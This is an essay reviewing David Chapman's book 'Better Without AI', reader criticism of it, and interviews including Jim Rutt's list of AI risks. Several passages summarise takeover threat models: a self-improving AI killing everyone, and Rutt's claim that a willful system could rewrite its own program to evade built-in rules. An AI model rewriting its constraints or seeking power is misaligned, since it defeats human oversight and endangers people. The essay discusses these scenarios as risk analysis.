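# David Chapman's "Better Without AI" and his podcast appearances, including The Jim Rutt Show

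## What "Better Without AI" argues

David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, published *Better without AI* in 2023. The book covers the dangers of AI and how people might do without it. It is free to read on the web and also comes in paperback and Kindle editions. Matt Arnold has recorded an audio reading of the whole book, and Chapman discussed nobility on *The Jim Rutt Show*, an interview podcast, in July 2025.

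Much of Chapman's other writing is about meaning. In *About my sites*, he describes a group of websites that present one story in several styles. One of them is *Meaningness*, a hypertext book on purpose, ethics, self and society that he is still adding to. Meaning is also a concern throughout *Better Without AI*, where the characteristic disaster is that people can no longer make sense of what is happening around them and so can no longer act.

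In *Better without AI*, Chapman calls such disasters "moderate apocalypses", by which he means anything short of extinction, up to the scale of the worst wars and oppressions in history. His introduction places them between two older concerns. AI ethics researchers study how governments and companies use existing systems to sort people unfairly, often along old lines of discrimination, while AI safety researchers study hypothetical future systems that might kill everyone. Chapman takes both concerns seriously, but thinks both groups have mostly neglected a middle range of dangers, worse than unfair sorting and more likely than extinction.

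The book's five parts cover what makes an AI dangerous, how existing AI could cause a disaster, what people can do about it, how science could advance without powerful AI, and what sort of future people would like. A technical companion, *Gradient Dissent*, is on the same website as the book.

### Scary AI

Chapman uses "Scary AI" for any AI that could cause disaster, whether or not it has a mind or goals of its own. People usually imagine a future machine that becomes conscious, develops its own desires and becomes a tyrant. According to the chapter summary on Chartable, a podcast directory, he objects that no one can explain clearly what would make such a machine exceptionally dangerous in a way that current AI is not. This picture also draws attention away from systems already in use.

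Chapman criticizes this picture one feature at a time, beginning with the mind. Nobody has a coherent account of what special ingredient intelligence requires or what it contributes to intelligent action, although people have a strong intuition that there is one, such as self-awareness. He suggests treating mental characteristics as being in the eye of the beholder, which makes them mostly irrelevant to risk.

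Chapman treats goals similarly. Most apocalyptic scenarios feature an autonomous agent, a system that pursues its own aims against human ones, and many people dismiss AI risk because they think machines cannot have real goals. Chapman replies that agency is a nebulous notion, and that removing "real" agency from a scenario does not seem to remove the danger. Arnold's notes to this chapter link to a video of white blood cells that look like agents. The comparison is apt because a white blood cell can follow chemical traces to a bacterium and kill it, whether or not the cell has goals.

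Chapman also argues that human-like agency is not the only dangerous kind, and that people who look only for that kind will overlook AI that causes "agent-like harms in inhuman ways". He can be read as saying that a harm may persist, adapt when someone interferes, and seem to have a direction, even though nothing in the system that produces it resembles a person with a plan.

In *Fluidity*, the podcast on which Arnold reads the book, Chapman also criticizes as simplistic the theories of motivation that writers on autonomous AI tend to assume. He objects to the confusion of motives with morals and warns that AI systems built on such ideas "would produce monsters". In a common simplified model of motivation, an agent assigns a number to every possible outcome and acts to make that number as large as possible. This model describes what moves an agent, but it is easy to confuse with a theory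 of what an agent ought to do, because utilitarian ethics also ranks outcomes by a single sum. The notes to the chapter point to Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

Chapman locates the danger of AI in its power, rather than in mind, goals or simple motives. The summary of Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023) states that "Superintelligence should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers." Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. On this view, a brilliant system that cannot act on the world is harmless, while a rather stupid one that chooses what a billion people read may not be. The practical response is to list plausible powers, work out the specific harms each could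 do, and protect against those. Chapman sees little point in asking when superintelligence will arrive, because nobody has coherently described what it is and, he thinks, a date would not help anyway. He considers the possibility of an AI apocalypse reason enough to try to avert one.

Chapman (2023) does not think the rival terms help either. He objects to "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks all three words mislead anyone trying to understand risks. He is less critical of "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically speeds up technology. He says it could be extremely good or extremely bad, but that there is no good explanation of how either would happen. He suspects that studying the causes of technological progress would be more useful than studying AI.

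In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2023) recommended Chapman on Scary AI and said he regretted signing a group statement on the subject. Schneier was also worried about power, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw defeats every system of the same type.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, were friendlier than one might expect. But one reviewer there made the serious complaint that Chapman is too quick to dismiss theoretical work on alignment (the effort to make AI pursue what people intend) as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility. The dismissal helps win over readers who distrust long deductive arguments for doom, and the reviewer considered it a strategic distortion of the facts.

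The same reviewer conceded half of Chapman's point. Chapman shows what extreme scenarios require by constructing one in which an AI improves itself at enormous speed, solves physics in seconds and kills everyone with nanomachines. Each of these steps is open to doubt. Alignment researchers usually answer that the nanomachines are only a placeholder for whatever a much cleverer system would invent. The reviewer was not sure this answer works, because the best substitute proposed, an engineered virus, would cause mass suffering but perhaps not extinction.

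Still, if the usual answer is right and a superintelligence would find powers that nobody can list beforehand, Chapman's advice to guard against specific, plausible ones leaves an unknown amount of risk unaddressed. His position implies a practical reply, that people can't act on a danger no one can describe. That seems right, but it isn't evidence that the remaining risk is small.

### Mooglebook and the moderate apocalypse

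Chapman's main example of a dangerous AI without a mind is one already running, which he calls Mooglebook. The name covers the large advertising-funded internet companies and the AI that selects what their users see. The central component is the recommender system, software that chooses and ranks posts, videos or advertisements for each user, usually to increase clicks or viewing time.

An example with invented numbers shows how such software can spread hostility without any intent to do so, just by counting clicks. Suppose a calm post gets 2 clicks per 100 views and an angry post gets 3. If each receives 5,000 views, the pair earns 100 + 150 = 250 clicks. If the angry post receives all 10,000 views, the total rises to 300, so a system that maximises clicks will show the angry post more. The shift can also be gradual. If the system divides each day's views in proportion to the previous day's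 clicks, starting from an even split, the ratio of angry to calm views grows by half every day, reaching (3/2)ⁿ to 1 after *n* days. The angry post has 60 per cent of the views after one day, 88 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten.

Chapman worries about the same process at the scale of whole systems of belief. He argues that recommender systems have unintentionally created new viral ideologies that corrode a society's capacity to think and act together. He considers this a major AI risk that may end in social collapse unless people tackle it directly. Arnold's notes mention a short story by Scott Alexander, "Sort By Controversial", about a program that generates statements so divisive that people who had got along well turn on one another.

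Chapman's introduction then moves from beliefs to institutions, describing governments that take radical actions their own leaders can't make sense of, corporations that find their own strategies incomprehensible, university courses that turn bizarre, and once-respected publications that put out persuasive nonsense. A pervasive helplessness may set in, or people may revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to survive, and in either case a moderate apocalypse is under way. Chapman writes that scenarios in which AI degrades critical institutions until they collapse seem to him "not just likely, but well under way", and that it may already be too late to shut the responsible systems down. He allows that such a collapse could end in extinction, but expects something more like the dictatorships, genocides and world wars of the twentieth century.

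The book also contains detailed scenarios. In one, as the LessWrong reviewer retells it, text generators tuned for engagement provoke people into political activism that leads to a world war. Another LessWrong reader found one of the scenarios absurd, then learned from the next chapter that Chapman had intended it to be. It can be hard to tell how literally he means what he writes. In the book's final part, he writes that "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences are controlling our brains". Taken literally, this revives the image of AI as a tyrant, which he spends the first part arguing against.

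The harshest written criticism came from MetaFilter, a general discussion site, after chavenet (2025) linked to the book that January in *Moderate apocalypses*. One commenter, klangklangston, found much of the book convincing until it reached a subject the commenter knew well. The commenter argued that an apocalypse by recommender system depends on "an overly-online view of human behavior", that Chapman's view of ideology is deterministic in a way history does not support, and that he badly underestimates how adaptable people are. Chapman did not reply in the thread.

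This is probably the strongest objection to the Mooglebook argument. The arithmetic in the click example shows what the system will display, but not how it will affect the people who see it, and 97 of every 100 views of the angry post end without a click. To get from there to a failing state, Chapman also has to show that exposure changes what people believe and that the changed beliefs disable institutions faster than people adapt. Both claims are reasonable enough to take seriously, but they are empirical, and the click mechanism doesn't support either of them.

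A LessWrong reader raised a related doubt about what would be new in this loss of understanding, since most people already do not understand many of the decisions that governments and organisations make. The book has a fair answer, because Chapman fears that the leaders themselves will lose track of why they are doing what they do.

Another LessWrong commenter questioned whether strongly optimising a stand-in measure, such as clicks, must ruin what people actually value, citing a debate about air conditioners. John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on the forum, had argued that shoppers buy an inferior design because they cannot see its main flaw. Other users then showed that the better design's advantage was smaller and less general than Wentworth had believed. This is thin evidence about recommender systems, because users cannot feel a society losing its shared understanding the way a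 buyer can feel whether a bedroom is cool.

The same commenter remarked that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. That record is stronger evidence against predictions of extinction than against Chapman's moderate apocalypses, which have precedents within living memory. But it does expose a gap in his method. Klangklangston complained that Chapman overrates far-fetched scenarios because he refuses to think through how likely they are. The complaint has some merit. Possibility may be reason enough to act, but people can't decide which of many possible disasters to work on first from possibility alone.

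In chavenet's thread, a commenter called Anonymous Function objected that Chapman uses "AI" to cover web advertising, corporate behaviour and various social ills. Another, Molesome, asked whether the root of the problem was capitalism, since AI depends on data collected for advertising. Chapman's broad usage does follow from his premises. If power matters and minds do not, software that decides what billions of people see belongs in the discussion, however simple its workings. But the objection matters when choosing a remedy. The system in the click example could run on a spreadsheet, without a neural network, so abolishing AI while leaving the advertising business as it was would leave much of the problem in place.

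### The case against building powerful AI

Chapman's general argument for stopping AI is that people concerned about it have written a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios that end badly and, he says, none that end well. He concludes that unless someone finds a specific beneficial path and good reasons to be confident in it, "we should shut AI down".

A LessWrong commenter flatly rejected Chapman's count of zero, citing the "natural abstraction" hypothesis, which might make alignment easier than feared. It holds that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. If so, researchers could hope to find recognisably human concepts inside an AI and use them to direct it. The commenter claimed only that the hypothesis could be true, and that even a weak version would help a great deal. This falls short of the specific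 path Chapman asks for, but it does cast doubt on the zero.

His other reason for stopping is the technology itself. Most current AI consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of numbers. Developers set these numbers by backpropagation, nudging each one many times in whatever direction reduces the error on examples. This nudging is called gradient descent, hence the title of the book's companion text, *Gradient Dissent*. In it, Chapman calls the networks expensive, poorly understood, deceptive, data-hungry, inherently limited and "unfixably unreliable".

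"Better Without AI" argues that AI researchers arrived at their systems by varying mechanisms to see what worked, without theoretical principles to guide them. The results can be amazing, but they are extremely prone to error. Misleading language, which Chapman calls "backpropaganda", makes the approach look better founded than it is. He also holds that few AI experiments test a meaningful hypothesis. He considers the best of the work scientifically excellent, but says it mostly concerns what happens during training, which has little bearing on what users and society need to know. Because engineering rests on scientific understanding, he concludes that current AI practice does not count as engineering either.

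He instead wants understanding that is "run-time, task-relevant, and algorithmic". That means explaining the steps a finished system takes to get its answer when someone uses it for its intended job. His worked example is image recognition. Analysis suggests that image classifiers succeed by checking for an enormous number of simple surface patterns in parallel, and Chapman had publicly suggested in February 2016 that they probably "cheat" by relying on colour and texture. Knowing this helps predict mistakes. For example, a system that identifies leopards by their spots may misclassify a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

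Anonymous Function had also read *Gradient Dissent*, and objected that Chapman ascribes "deceptive cunning" to the mathematics used in training. The commenter saw the whole thing as a polemic by someone who earned a doctorate in an earlier AI boom and resents the success of neural networks. Resentment would not make Chapman's argument about reliability wrong. The objection about cunning is stronger, because a writer who considers minds irrelevant to AI risk and complains about misleading language ought to be wary of calling a network deceptive. Chapman's argument also has a weakness in substance. "Unfixably" and "inherently limited" are forecasts, and AI progress since 2023 is strong evidence against the one about limits.

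The book turns all this into seven kinds of action, with suggestions for the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organisations, funders and governments:

- End digital surveillance. Databases of personal information gathered on the internet are a main resource for harmful AI.
- Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity. In many doom scenarios an AI gains power by breaking into computers, which is easy today because companies have little incentive to secure them.
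- Mistrust machine learning. People should avoid it where they can, regulate it and replace it.
- Fight unsafe AI with science and engineering, of the neglected kind that *Gradient Dissent* describes.
- Spurn artificial ideology, meaning the viral belief systems that recommender systems have created.
- Recognise that AI is probably net harmful. Chapman would shut down present and near-future systems and not wait in the hope that someone makes them safe.
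- Create a negative public image for AI.

Several of these follow from the advice to fear power. Surveillance data and insecure computers give power to any harmful system, mindless or not, and better security is worth having even if every AI scenario in the book is wrong. The LessWrong reviewer liked this side of the book best and compared it to consumer protection, a field that has won real victories and where people without the mathematics for alignment theory can be useful.

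A second LessWrong reader saw a collective action problem in shutting AI down, because each developer gains by staying in the race however dangerous it is for everyone. Someone asked how racing could be rational if it is likely to kill the racer. Each developer probably rates the danger lower than the critics do, or expects the others to continue regardless. Another commenter thought that only a huge disaster, short of extinction, would create the will for a global ban. Chapman's security proposals largely avoid the collective action problem, because whoever adopts them benefits immediately.

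The seventh action depends on the claim that bad publicity would remove funders' incentive to pay for AI research, according to Arnold's episode summary in *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI*. Chapman has in mind advertising companies, which may fund the research mainly to look good and so offset the obvious harms they do. MetaFilter readers supplied perhaps the best argument against this plan. One quoted an article on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which argued that talk of an all-powerful and dangerous AI serves as marketing, because executives want to harness anything that powerful. Another used the usual nickname for this, "criti-hype". If that is right, the kind of bad publicity matters a great deal. Chapman calls AI shoddy and unreliable, which might discourage investment, but he also calls it apocalyptic, which might attract more.

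Finally, Chapman answers people who accept the dangers of AI but want what it might bring, such as cures for diseases. He grants that their motive is altruistic, but proposes that AI may be unnecessary for radical progress, or even irrelevant to it. He favours building narrow systems specialised for particular technical tasks, which he considers probably feasible, useful and safe, but he doubts that science is held back by the lack of a great deal of general intelligence. Progress requires experiments, and he thinks the proposals for speeding it up by using AI to automate them are mistaken. He would look instead at the obstacles that institutions put in scientists' way, at what exceptional scientists do differently from mediocre ones, and at the uncommon social groupings, which he calls "scenius", that breakthroughs tend to come from.

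Removing obstacles to research would be a good idea with or without AI, but that doesn't justify giving up powerful AI. For that, Chapman needs the forgone benefits to be small, and his claim that it "may be unnecessary" does not establish this. Readers on the two forums hardly discussed the point. The closest remark came from the LessWrong commenter who distrusted predictions of catastrophe, and who added that most technologies turn out to matter less than people expect. That would support Chapman's argument about cures but weaken his argument about catastrophe.

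## The podcast record and the conversation with Jim Rutt

Most of the audio about *Better Without AI* is readings of the book, one of them by a computer. Chapman writes on his website that hosts have invited him onto many podcast episodes to discuss his themes, but web searches turned up no interview about the book from 2023 or 2024. The Jim Rutt Show's numbered episodes for 2023 have no gaps, and none features Chapman.

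### Readings and earlier interviews

Two recorded interviews with Chapman predate the book. Matt Arnold released both in 2021 as bonus episodes of Fluidity, and his descriptions of them appear on ivy.fm's directory page *Podcasts about meaningness*. The 14 April episode is an excerpt of about 20 minutes in which Arnold and Chapman discuss plans for finishing *Meaningness*. The 14 October episode runs for 55 minutes and is about nihilism. While Arnold was recording, Chapman had added about six episodes' worth of chapters on nihilism, so Arnold decided to go back and read them out of order.

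The podcast Do Explain ran a six-part "Chapman Series" between January 2022 and April 2023. Chapman himself is not listed as a guest. The host, Christofer, discusses Chapman's ideas with Jake Orthwein, a writer and filmmaker, and in the last two parts with Lulie Tanett, who writes about philosophy. The episodes mainly cover *Meaningness* and *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, Chapman's book on going beyond formal rationality in technical work. The last two parts came out about two months after *Better Without AI*, and one of them discusses the frame problem, the old AI problem of how a system can tell which facts its actions leave unchanged.

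The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into synthetic speech, released a three-minute episode about the new book on 15 February 2023. It was a reading of a LessWrong post by Daniel Filan with excerpts from Chapman's introduction, and was probably the first podcast reading of Chapman's case against AI.

Arnold began his own reading on 20 August 2023, with Chapman's permission. He narrates the text and does not interview Chapman, so Chapman answers no objections. According to Chartable, Arnold reached the chapter on Scary AI a week later and the disaster scenarios in November, after a break to run Fluidity Forum. In April 2024 he paused the book again to read a separate Chapman essay on scientific research to an audience on a floating platform in a lake during a solar eclipse.

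The reading of the main text ended on 23 June 2024, according to Play Podcasts, another directory. Arnold then read *Gradient Dissent* in nine episodes totaling just under three hours, and finished on 19 January 2025.

The recordings also come with Arnold's reading lists, which are sometimes more even-handed than the chapters. In the chapter on text generators, Chapman suggests that quite different methods might fix their defects. Arnold's notes link to several papers on retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages in a database instead of relying only on what its network stored during training. They also link to essays by Gwern Branwen and Rich Sutton, who think more computing power tends to beat cleverer design. Chapman leaves open whether better text generators would be good or bad, which is a fair question for someone who fears power, because a more reliable system is also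 more powerful.

### Chapman and Rutt on nobility

Chapman's conversation with Jim Rutt came out on 3 July 2025 as *EP 308 David Chapman on Rethinking Nobility*. Chapman and Rutt, who has designed online products since 1980, discussed a group of essays Chapman had been writing about power and how to use it well. In *Nobility*, his index to the essays, Chapman names three that the episode covers: "Ofermōd", "You should be a God-Emperor" and "Software engineers are eating the world". He calls Rutt a skilled interviewer and says the conversation was a lot of fun.

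Chapman uses "nobility" to mean "the wise and just use of power". It doesn't require a title or a high position, because people can be noble by using whatever abilities they have to serve others. He also describes nobility as an aspiration, and as the development of qualities that every human is born with. His first short piece on the subject dates from 2010. In a later essay, "Seeing like a Good King", he recommends that everyone aspire to be a good king, meaning someone who uses power wisely, creatively and justly.

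The most contestable part of this is Chapman's distinction between nobility and moral virtue. In *Nobility and virtue are distinct sorts of goodness*, he argues that the two are compatible but don't always coincide, and that putting nobility below virtue causes social, cultural and political trouble. He compares nobility to dark matter, the unseen mass whose gravity holds galaxies together, and thinks that societies disintegrate without it. Elsewhere in the series, he explains current political dysfunction by drawing on the many civilisations that have had a priesthood separate from the aristocracy. He made a similar point as satire in 2016, shortly before the American presidential election, and now wonders whether the piece was a serious proposal.

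The distinction has an obvious difficulty, because classical ethics counts both wisdom and justice among the four cardinal virtues. Chapman seems to use "virtue" more narrowly, for the goodness a community expects of its members rather than the goodness of a government. That makes the distinction workable, since a kind and honest person can govern badly. But it still depends heavily on what "just" means, and people who disagree about politics usually disagree about justice too.

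The episode notes first list character and virtue, which they call "risible" concepts, then elite education and whether nobility is a matter of intention or status. The next topic is *The Battle of Maldon*, an Old English poem about a Viking invasion in August 991. The English commander, Byrhtnoth, lets the invaders cross a causeway so that the two sides can fight on open ground, and he dies in the defeat that follows. The poet blames his *ofermōd*, a word translators usually render as pride or overconfidence.

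In *Ofermōd*, Chapman (2025) connects the battle to his belief that the United States no longer has a real ruling class. The essay also covers postmodernism, the dysfunction of Harvard and the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, before his fraud conviction. The episode's list of topics includes Bankman-Fried, effective altruism, Elon Musk and hubris.

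Bankman-Fried is a hard case for anyone who defines nobility by intention. He said he was making money to give it away, which sounds much like using one's abilities in the service of others, but he took billions of dollars from his customers. Only the words "wise and just" in Chapman's definition can exclude him, so good intentions cannot be enough.

Later topics include meritocracy, Tolkien's models of nobility and Nietzsche's two moralities. Nietzsche contrasted a master morality, which prizes strength and nobility, with a slave morality, which prizes humility and pity and, he thought, grew out of resentment of the strong. Chapman thinks the contrast rests on mistaken metaphysical assumptions deep in Western thought. He argues in "You should be a God-Emperor" that Vajrayana, a branch of Buddhism he describes as life-affirming, clears up the confusion. He also thinks popular followers of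 Nietzsche often mistakenly treat vice as noble. He holds that vice is the opposite of virtue, and that people who make a show of their vices may be attempting a misplaced sort of heroism.

"Software engineers are eating the world" takes its title from an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen on how software was taking over one industry after another. Chapman's version is about the people who write the software. He thinks they have probably gained more power outside their own field than any other class has, which puts them in an exceptionally good position to take up the responsibility of nobility. The episode notes then list meta-rationality in the technology industry, new institutions, and hopes for a more playful and connected future.

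AI appears in the notes only where Chapman's biography mentions his doctorate. He and Rutt could still have discussed it briefly during the conversation. The notes also list topics without the speakers' positions, so they don't show where Rutt disagreed.

Still, the essay on software engineers is clearly relevant to *Better Without AI*, because both are about power. The book is a call for computer professionals to help keep AI from gaining power, and the essay is a call for them to recognise how much they already have and use it well. These fit together if a noble engineer would refuse to build a dangerous system. But a refusal may just leave the work to someone less scrupulous, which is the collective action problem that LessWrong readers saw in Chapman's call to shut AI down. Good intentions would probably not be enough without institutions that could restrain the less scrupulous, and those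 are much harder to produce.

### Rutt's own list of AI risks

Rutt set out his views on AI in episode 231, from March 2024, when the podcaster Vance Crowe guest-hosted and interviewed him. The episode was not a reply to Chapman, and neither he nor his book appears in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*. Rutt had been building a list of AI risks and had already discussed the main categories the previous June as a guest on another podcast, Clearer Thinking (2023). He planned to cover eight risks with Crowe and ended up with nine.

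Rutt and Chapman disagree most about superintelligence. Rutt came to take it seriously as he learned how weak human cognition is, and he expects that machines will one day be to people roughly what people are to ants. He guessed that AI as good as humans in almost every domain was 10 to 20 years away, a kind of forecast that Chapman considers useless.

For Rutt, much then depends on how quickly such a system could improve itself. In his illustration, a machine 1.1 times as smart as a person designs a successor that is 1.3 times as smart, and later generations reach 2, 5, 100 and 1,000. Reaching 1,000 takes only five redesigns because the jumps become so large. If each generation were 20 per cent smarter than the one before, it would take 38. How long each redesign takes matters just as much, and here Chapman's insistence that progress requires experiments is somewhat persuasive, because even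 a very clever designer may have to wait for results.

Rutt did not commit to the fast version, which might take hours or months, or to a slow one lasting years or even centuries. But he had never heard a convincing account of how humanity would survive the fast one, so he wanted continued funding for researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose assumptions about motivation Chapman criticises. Such funding is a reasonable hedge against powers that nobody can list beforehand, the risk that Chapman's method leaves out.

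Crowe asked whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would be enough. Rutt thought they would fail against a smart and somewhat willful system, because it could rewrite its own program, much as human hackers already alter computer memory. Chapman, by contrast, tries to leave will out of his argument. Both men agree that computers are easy to break into, but Rutt concludes that built-in rules will not hold, while Chapman wants engineers to fix the computers.

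Rutt and Chapman agree most closely about epistemic decay, the risk that Rutt rated as most likely to do serious damage. He fears that conspiracy theories, false information and junk written to attract advertising will leave people unable to make reasonable judgments about where their society is going. This closely resembles Chapman's moderate apocalypse, but Chapman describes recommender systems that create ideologies without anyone intending it, while Rutt puts more of the blame on people who spread falsehoods on purpose. Rutt expected language models to help these people by producing many versions of each falsehood.

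Rutt's example was the COVID epidemic, which he said had completely changed how people think about vaccines. He did not believe this could have happened before the internet. That is too strong, since newspapers and television did much to spread the false claim linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which reduced vaccination in Britain after 1998. But changed beliefs about vaccines do have practical consequences, and the Mooglebook argument needs more cases like this.

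Rutt was as hostile as Chapman to at least one recommender system. He considered TikTok brilliantly designed to addict its users, after which it can feed them anything, and thought giving it to a 12-year-old might be worse than giving the child cigarettes. His defences were mostly personal, such as turning off notifications and usually leaving social media from July until the start of January. He said that he can see through the manipulation for about a month after he returns, but then it slowly draws him in again. Chapman also tells readers that they can resist, but he wants governments and funders to act as well.

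Chapman and Rutt differ more sharply over whether AI should be part of the solution. Rutt hoped that entrepreneurs would build personal AI assistants to filter what reaches each user, as spam filters do for email. A good filter would also hurt the producers of junk, because if only 1 per cent of it got through, each item read would have to earn a hundred times as much to cover the same costs.

The comparison with spam is imperfect because nearly everyone agrees that a fraudulent email is unwelcome, while people often enjoy the posts that mislead them. An assistant that learns what its user likes is also a recommender system, and could repeat the faults of the old ones. Who pays for it would make a large difference, because if users paid, its developer would have less reason to maximise clicks and would avoid the advertising business that Chapman blames for much of the harm.

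Rutt was also an enthusiastic user of the technology Chapman wants people to avoid. He had helped build a program that used 11 language models to write film scripts, and he estimated that it cut the work on a two-hour film from perhaps 500 hours to about 20. He knew the models made things up, and he thought a lawyer who had filed briefs with invented cases should probably be disbarred. Rutt thought a person should deal with this unreliability by checking the output and taking moral responsibility for it, whereas Chapman wants to replace the technology.

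Another item on Rutt's list weakens his own answer. He worried that people who hand over a task lose the ability to do it, and sometimes a second ability they had not noticed. People who rely on calculators, for instance, become worse at rough estimates. Crowe had tried going a month without GPS and could not find his way around a town where he had lived for five years. Rutt suspected that people who let a model write their outlines might lose some capacity to think through complicated ideas. If so, the human check will get worse as people come to depend on the models. Chapman's scenario of leaders who no longer understand their own decisions could then also come about without a viral ideology.

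Chapman and Rutt both worry about surveillance. Rutt said the Chinese government was using AI to combine data from cameras and phones, creating a police state beyond anything Stalin could have imagined. Chapman worries more broadly about personal data, whoever collected it. Rutt also listed more ordinary dangers, such as fraud using faked video of a company executive, and growing inequality between people who can use AI well and those who cannot.

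Rutt was much more pessimistic about stopping AI. He called the collective action problem a "multipolar trap", and saw some truth in the argument that an American slowdown would let China reach superintelligence first. He also did not expect useful laws. He saw close to zero chance that a US senator could make intelligent decisions about these risks, and argued that a constitution written in 1787 was no longer adequate. He wanted a new political structure that would attract better people, but doubted that Americans would adopt one in time.

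If Rutt is right about governments, Chapman's proposals for regulation, including mandatory cybersecurity, are unlikely to succeed. Rutt's own remedy is even less likely to succeed, since replacing a constitution is harder than passing a law. He also saw change as urgent. He belongs to a group that wants to replace the current social and economic system, which they call Game A and expect to destroy itself. His rough guess was that it might last another 60 years, and that AI could cut this to 30 by speeding everything up. Part of his evidence for the speed-up was that he was writing software at least three times faster with ChatGPT, but this does not show how much sooner civilisation would fail.

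## Chapman's later statements on AI and the evidence since 2023

Chapman has written much less about AI since *Better Without AI*, and he sounds less sure about where it is going. On 31 March 2024, he published "How not to predict the future of AI" in his newsletter, *News and Notes*. One section discusses the claim that opinions about AI are based on "feels alone". This claim is awkward for the book, whose view that AI is probably net harmful is also an opinion about AI. But Chapman had based his case on the possibility of an apocalypse rather than a forecast, which someone can do while thinking all the predictions are guesswork.

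### From the book to the coding agents

By autumn 2024 Chapman had stopped writing about AI. In *Ask Me Anything! October 2024 edition*, a live video session, Chapman (2024) said the AI book was finished and that he might add to its website later. He said that for the moment he had "nothing to say, because nobody knows what's going on".

However, when asked about a technology company he once ran, Chapman said he had left AI research partly because he increasingly thought that progress in AI, if it came, would probably be bad. He said he still believed this on the whole. The company managed chemical information for firms looking for new drugs, which he chose as the most useful work he could do with his technical skills. This is close to the book's recommendation to build narrow software for particular scientific jobs. His experience is weak support for that approach, however, because after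 a few years he decided that the pharmaceutical industry was a dead end too.

Chapman also left AI because he could see no way for the field to advance. He had come to agree with Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and prominent critic of AI, that the field was a dead end because it was based on rationalism, roughly the assumption that intelligent action comes from formal reasoning about an explicit description of the world. Chapman and his collaborator Phil Agre tried to develop an alternative, with some success. Dreyfus may well have been right about the methods of the time, but the field did advance, mainly through neural networks. Chapman was well informed and did not foresee this, which makes it easier to believe that nobody can foresee what comes next.

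Chapman said in the session that the mind had fascinated him as a child but no longer did, because he doesn't think minds have much to do with thinking. This helps explain why he is indifferent in the book to whether Scary AI has a mind. He wants to avoid a tiresome debate, but he also thinks the concept of mind explains little even about people.

He also said that he mostly does not argue for beliefs and prefers to offer distinctions, which he regards as useful or useless for a purpose rather than true or false. Some of *Better Without AI* reads better this way. The claim that power matters and minds do not can be read as advice on where to look for danger, which is useful if it helps people notice the dangers in time. Other parts of the book can't be read this way, such as the claim that recommender systems are already causing institutions to collapse, because it is either true or false.

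According to figures given in the same session, fewer than 250 paperback and Kindle copies of the book existed, while almost anything Chapman posts online gets more than 2,000 readers. Both are small audiences for a book that asks the general public to turn against an industry. Chapman had finished the text in February 2023 but was ill for most of that year, so the paperback came out ten months after the free version, and he suspected that anyone interested had already read it on the web.

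The episodes of Chapman's own *Meaningness Podcast* from December 2025 to May 2026 are mainly about Buddhism and meaning, and AI comes up mostly in asides. In a joke about enlightenment, there would be no point in asking ChatGPT for directions to Paris if you were already there. Chapman also warns readers that an AI-generated transcript is inaccurate and in places misleading. The warning is consistent with the book's low opinion of machine learning, but he published the transcript anyway, apparently because he thought an unreliable transcript was better than none.

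A conversation from April 2026 is more relevant to what Chapman wrote later that year. He and Andrew Conner discussed the psychologist John Vervaeke's idea of a "meaning crisis", in which modern people have lost something that earlier societies had. Conner had written an essay on the subject. Chapman disagreed with the idea from the start. He thinks that nothing has been lost and that people now understand meaning far better than ever before.

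Chapman's most definite recent statement about what AI can do concerns programming. It appears in *When engineering gets 100% meta-rational*, a post in *Software, meta-rationally*, his series on the judgment that programming requires. The post is dated 24 February 2026 in the series index. Chapman opens by announcing that AI made software engineering obsolete three months earlier, then qualifies this. Many people with relevant expertise, he writes, say that coding agents, programs that write software from a general description of what someone wants, can often build a complex application from scratch and get it right, while others call this hype. He guesses that the claim is somewhat exaggerated but "moderately true now", and likely to be mostly true fairly soon.

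This is hard to reconcile with calling the technology "unfixably unreliable", unless an unreliable component can be part of a reliable process. In programming it often can, because a computer can run the result and test it. Suppose an agent gets a task right 70 per cent of the time, each attempt is independent, and the tests catch every failure. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3ᵏ, which is 97 per cent for three attempts and 99.8 per cent for five. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and real tests miss things, so the true improvement is smaller. But the example shows why unreliability has mattered less in programming than a reader of *Gradient Dissent* would expect. Chapman's criticism still applies where no one can easily check the answer, such as when asking whether a policy will wreck an institution.

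Chapman concluded that demand for "meta-rational" skill was about to explode. He means the ability to work out what the problem is and to judge which formal method suits it, if any does. He may be right, but the argument creates a problem for his other work. Both the book and his 2025 essay on software engineers count on the power engineers hold, and an engineer who refuses to do routine work has much less leverage if coding agents can do it.

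### "Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe"

Chapman (2026) returned to the future of AI in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* on 26 October 2026. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts impending doom. He describes three possibilities: superintelligent AI may well cause doom, it may bring about a eucatastrophe that solves everyone's problems, or it may never happen. He writes that neither he nor anyone else has any idea which, and in support he links to the section on feelings in the 2024 newsletter.

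Chapman then asks what people would find meaningful if things went surprisingly well. He grants that no one can foresee what a superintelligence would do, and cites the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described the arrival of such machines as "an opaque wall across the future". But he argues that people who survived and remained human would not be so different from people now, so we can think about what they might do. He considers this worthwhile because people who cannot imagine a good future are less likely to get one, and he is even more interested in what it reveals about meaning in the present.

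Chapman's argument begins with what he calls lite nihilism, the sense that nothing is meaningful enough. People who feel this suppose that proper meaning must be eternal, objective or cosmic. When they can't find any, they imagine that it exists somewhere else, perhaps in a spiritual realm, and discount the meanings they have. Chapman thinks this search defeats itself, and that giving it up is an antidote to nihilism rather than a surrender to it.

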